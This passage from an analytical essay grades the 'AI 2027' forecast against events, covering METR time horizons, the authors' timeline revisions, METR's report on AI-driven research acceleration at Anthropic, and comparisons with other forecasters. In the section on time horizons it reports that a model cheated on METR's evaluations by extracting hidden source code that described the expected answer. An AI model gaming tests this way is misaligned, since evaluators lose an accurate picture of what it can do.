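| $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | October 2025 | behind |
| AI speeds up software research | late-2025 estimate no higher than the story's starting value | behind |
| The public pays more attention to AI | the chosen survey shows no change | far behind |
| China pools its AI projects in mid-2026 | no sign of it | missed |

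The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI, but wonders whether it chose the wrong survey to measure this, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago. It also doubts that the leading companies have reached the level of security described in the scenario, which would protect them against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees.

Research speed scored poorly because Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is close to their old estimate for the beginning, so the multiplier shows almost no progress, even though AI's contribution grew that year. They accept that "pace" is an awkward word for this.

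### Choices that a self-grader controls

The SWE-bench result depends heavily on the starting point. A forum user commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) said the best score at the time of publication was about 64%, well below the 72% that the authors started from. From 64%, the gain is 10.5 points out of 21, and the ratio rises from 0.19 to 0.5.

The result also depends on which predicted curve is used. The time horizon had moved at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the misdrawn curve that most readers saw, and at 1.04 times when measured against the curve the model implied. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed both figures. The 0.66 figure is the fairer test of what they told the public, while 1.04 is the fairer test of their model.

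In its August 2026 regrading, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70–90%. It had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst results. If the earlier 65% and the later 75% were comparable, the pace in the first half of 2026 would have been about 90%. But part of the rise may come from dropping those predictions.

Some predictions also concern quantities that outsiders can't observe, such as the size of secret training runs, so the authors grade them against their own guesses. They grade the claims in the story's prose even more loosely. For example, they judged a passage about coding agents that take instructions over Slack to be right in spirit, although they didn't think people used agents that way much.

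There is little sign that they used this freedom to make themselves look good. They published the spreadsheet, and their headline result in February was near the bottom of the range they had calculated. Still, it would be better if someone else did the grading.

Outside reviewers have so far graded only parts of the scenario. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s curve, which showed four hours by the end of the year, and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. No model did, but according to Todd the best one passed three hours in April 2026, so the forecast was off by months on the public graph. Another forum user, sorenj, fitted a curve to METR's data in *sorenj s shortform* and found progress close to the scenario's track, while conceding that this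 was "the part of AI 2027 that was easy to predict".

In April 2026, the Observer (2026) judged that the scenario had been right about agents, which did far better in coding than in shopping, but wrong about the economy. The scenario places economic disruption at the end of 2026, while the reviewer thinks AI was already removing entry-level jobs. The evidence for these job losses is thin. Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.7% in late 2025, against 4.4% overall, but that alone doesn't show that AI caused the gap.

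METR's measurements are the most important outside evidence, though Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines supplement, also contributed to METR's latest capability update.

### How the authors' dates moved

The forecasters have revised their dates several times, sometimes earlier and sometimes later, for different reasons. Some of the dates are for different milestones and cannot be compared directly.

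| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo found the argument behind the RE-Bench model convincing |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | – | discussion after GPT-5 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | new model, with weaker early speed-ups |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster measured progress |
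| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | new methods, similar answers |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces researchers | probably 2027 | probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Kokotajlo revised his forecast in August 2025 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and put an 80% horizon of one month about four years away. This was reasonable given the evidence at the time. But the 80% horizon was three hours in April 2026, and if it doubled every four months from then, it would reach one month in early 2028, more than a year sooner.

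In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its old one. The change was mostly a correction to the model, and newspapers that treated the later dates as a sign of slowing AI misread it.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly responded to new evidence. After METR published better measurements and tested more models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer, but it rests on a judgment about what the milestone requires, which METR's data can't confirm.

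In August the group added two other ways of setting the target for an automated coder. One extrapolates revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, where 2 means that programmers work twice as fast. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time to automated coder = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift at the milestone and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and 5 months for D. The formula gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. Using his lower bound of 1.04 for today's uplift would add almost two years. That figure comes from a METR study whose participants may have been those who expected the least from AI. If programmers are already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, and the doubling time is 3.5 months,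 the milestone is only nine months away.

All three methods gave nearly the same date, but their agreement is only weak evidence for it. Kokotajlo was struck that they reached it "independently". Although the methods use different data, the same few people chose the parameters. The group admits that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his numbers.

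In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of a group of forecasters, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up, would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, in November, the group forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

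### The report behind the November revision

The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central result, that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

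METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 puts the speed-up from AI at about 1.7. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026. If METR is right, the model clearly failed by predicting progress that was too slow, whereas its predecessor's known bugs had erred towards fast progress.

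Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The size of the lead depends on how the overall speed-up is converted into faster algorithmic progress. The original scenario assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 means algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast. In the scenario, algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 3 times as fast in January 2027. They would reach 2.4 around the autumn of 2026, which would put the world roughly on schedule.

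METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. According to Infobae, it warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Staff told METR in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying rate. The acceleration shows up clearly only when the unreleased models are included.

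Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the result surprised him as well as the AI Futures Project. But converting METR's estimate into a date adds further uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, and the median date for the superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. Because the model gave this observation less than a 4% chance, the remaining runs are unusual ones, and the model may be wrong in ways that affect them too. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out further acceleration, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

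The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project made this condition explicit only in August, after finding that its members had been making different assumptions. The condition is sensible, but it makes the forecast harder to score. The Indian Express reports that Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support the idea. If they do slow down and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, the forecast will be neither confirmed nor refuted.

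### What time horizons can still resolve

METR's time horizons remain the best public check on the speed of AI coding, though the latest values are uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could count such a run as a success or a failure, and the horizon depends heavily on that choice.

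The task suite was also running out of long problems. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

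Longer tasks could help determine the shape of the curve. Without research speed-ups, *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve reaches an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026, about 14 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Todd says the best model reached three hours that month, when the constant curve gives a little over two. Todd's report slightly favours the superexponential curve, but the difference is too small to decide between them. By February 2027 the constant curve gives 10 hours and the superexponential curve gives 38. METR could tell those apart if it had enough tasks of that length and could control the cheating.

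Time horizons reveal much less about judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so these results are stronger evidence against the early arrival of a superhuman researcher than against that of an automated coder.

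Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tests are misleading even about ordinary research work. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI manages much shorter tasks than METR's curve or *AI 2027* implies. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either predicts. Four months is a short period, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. But an automated coder has to do real work, so if the gap keeps widening, extending METR's curve will give dates that are too early.

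### How other forecasters did

Todd checked forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

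| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
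| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast higher scores on the two tests than most of the panel did, but his forecasts were still far too low. He was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that scores tend to rise along a curve, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

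AI advanced in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that this would happen by December 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though mathematicians have not formally validated it.

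Todd's comparison is convincing about benchmarks, but its timing exaggerates the pattern. Several of the questions are about the end of 2026, and he wrote in October. A forecast that is too low can be proven wrong as soon as AI passes the number, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The questions also mostly depend on the general pace of AI, so getting all five wrong is closer to making one mistake than five.

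He is generous to company leaders: he says that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. At the slow end, that is 33% of the predicted pace, about half the figure Lifland and Kokotajlo gave for their own scenario in February.

The cautious forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most of the panel expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd sees none. That fits Ngo's complaint that AI systems with high test scores have changed the world less than people would once have guessed. A single ranking of forecasters would therefore be inadequate, since someone could be badly wrong about mathematics and right about jobs.

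FutureSearch disagreed with *AI 2027*, expecting superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters predicted. In October 2025, six months after *AI 2027* was published, it still defended what it called the "Not-So-Fast Thesis" (FutureSearch, 2025). Revenue, time horizons and METR's report have since provided evidence against that thesis. But FutureSearch's median forecast was in the early 2030s, so it could be shown wrong soon only if superhuman coders arrived early.

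### A sound model and a correct date

If a superhuman coder does arrive in 2027, that won't show that titotal was wrong about the timelines model, though many people will conclude that it does. A flawed model can still produce a correct forecast. titotal showed that the curve had little support in the data and that the published graph did not come from the model, and neither finding depends on what happens in 2027. The model's authors accepted the finding about the graph and several other criticisms.

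titotal also declined to offer a date, so no arrival date can prove titotal's forecast wrong. Events have tested some of the curves in the critique, though. Two of the six, including *AI 2027*'s own superexponential curve with Jurkovic's values, reached 1.5 months of work by mid-2026. The actual 80% horizon that spring was about three hours.

An event arriving later than forecast does not prove that the model was badly built, because a model that gives an event a 30% chance of happening by a certain date also gives a 70% chance that it won't.

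Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. The original time-horizon model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave about 30%.

| | Original model, 55% | Corrected model, 30% |
|---|---|---|
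| Superhuman coder by the end of 2027 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| No superhuman coder by then | 0.30 | 0.09 |

An early arrival would give the model with the known errors the better score. Its authors would still have been right to correct those errors, because they had no reason to think the errors offset whatever else the model was missing.

One event is too little to judge either version. A reviewer needs many forecasts with stated probabilities and fixed deadlines, which LEAP and the Metaculus series on *AI 2027* collect. But questions about benchmarks, revenue and research speed tend to resolve the same way, so the series will provide fewer independent tests than it has questions.
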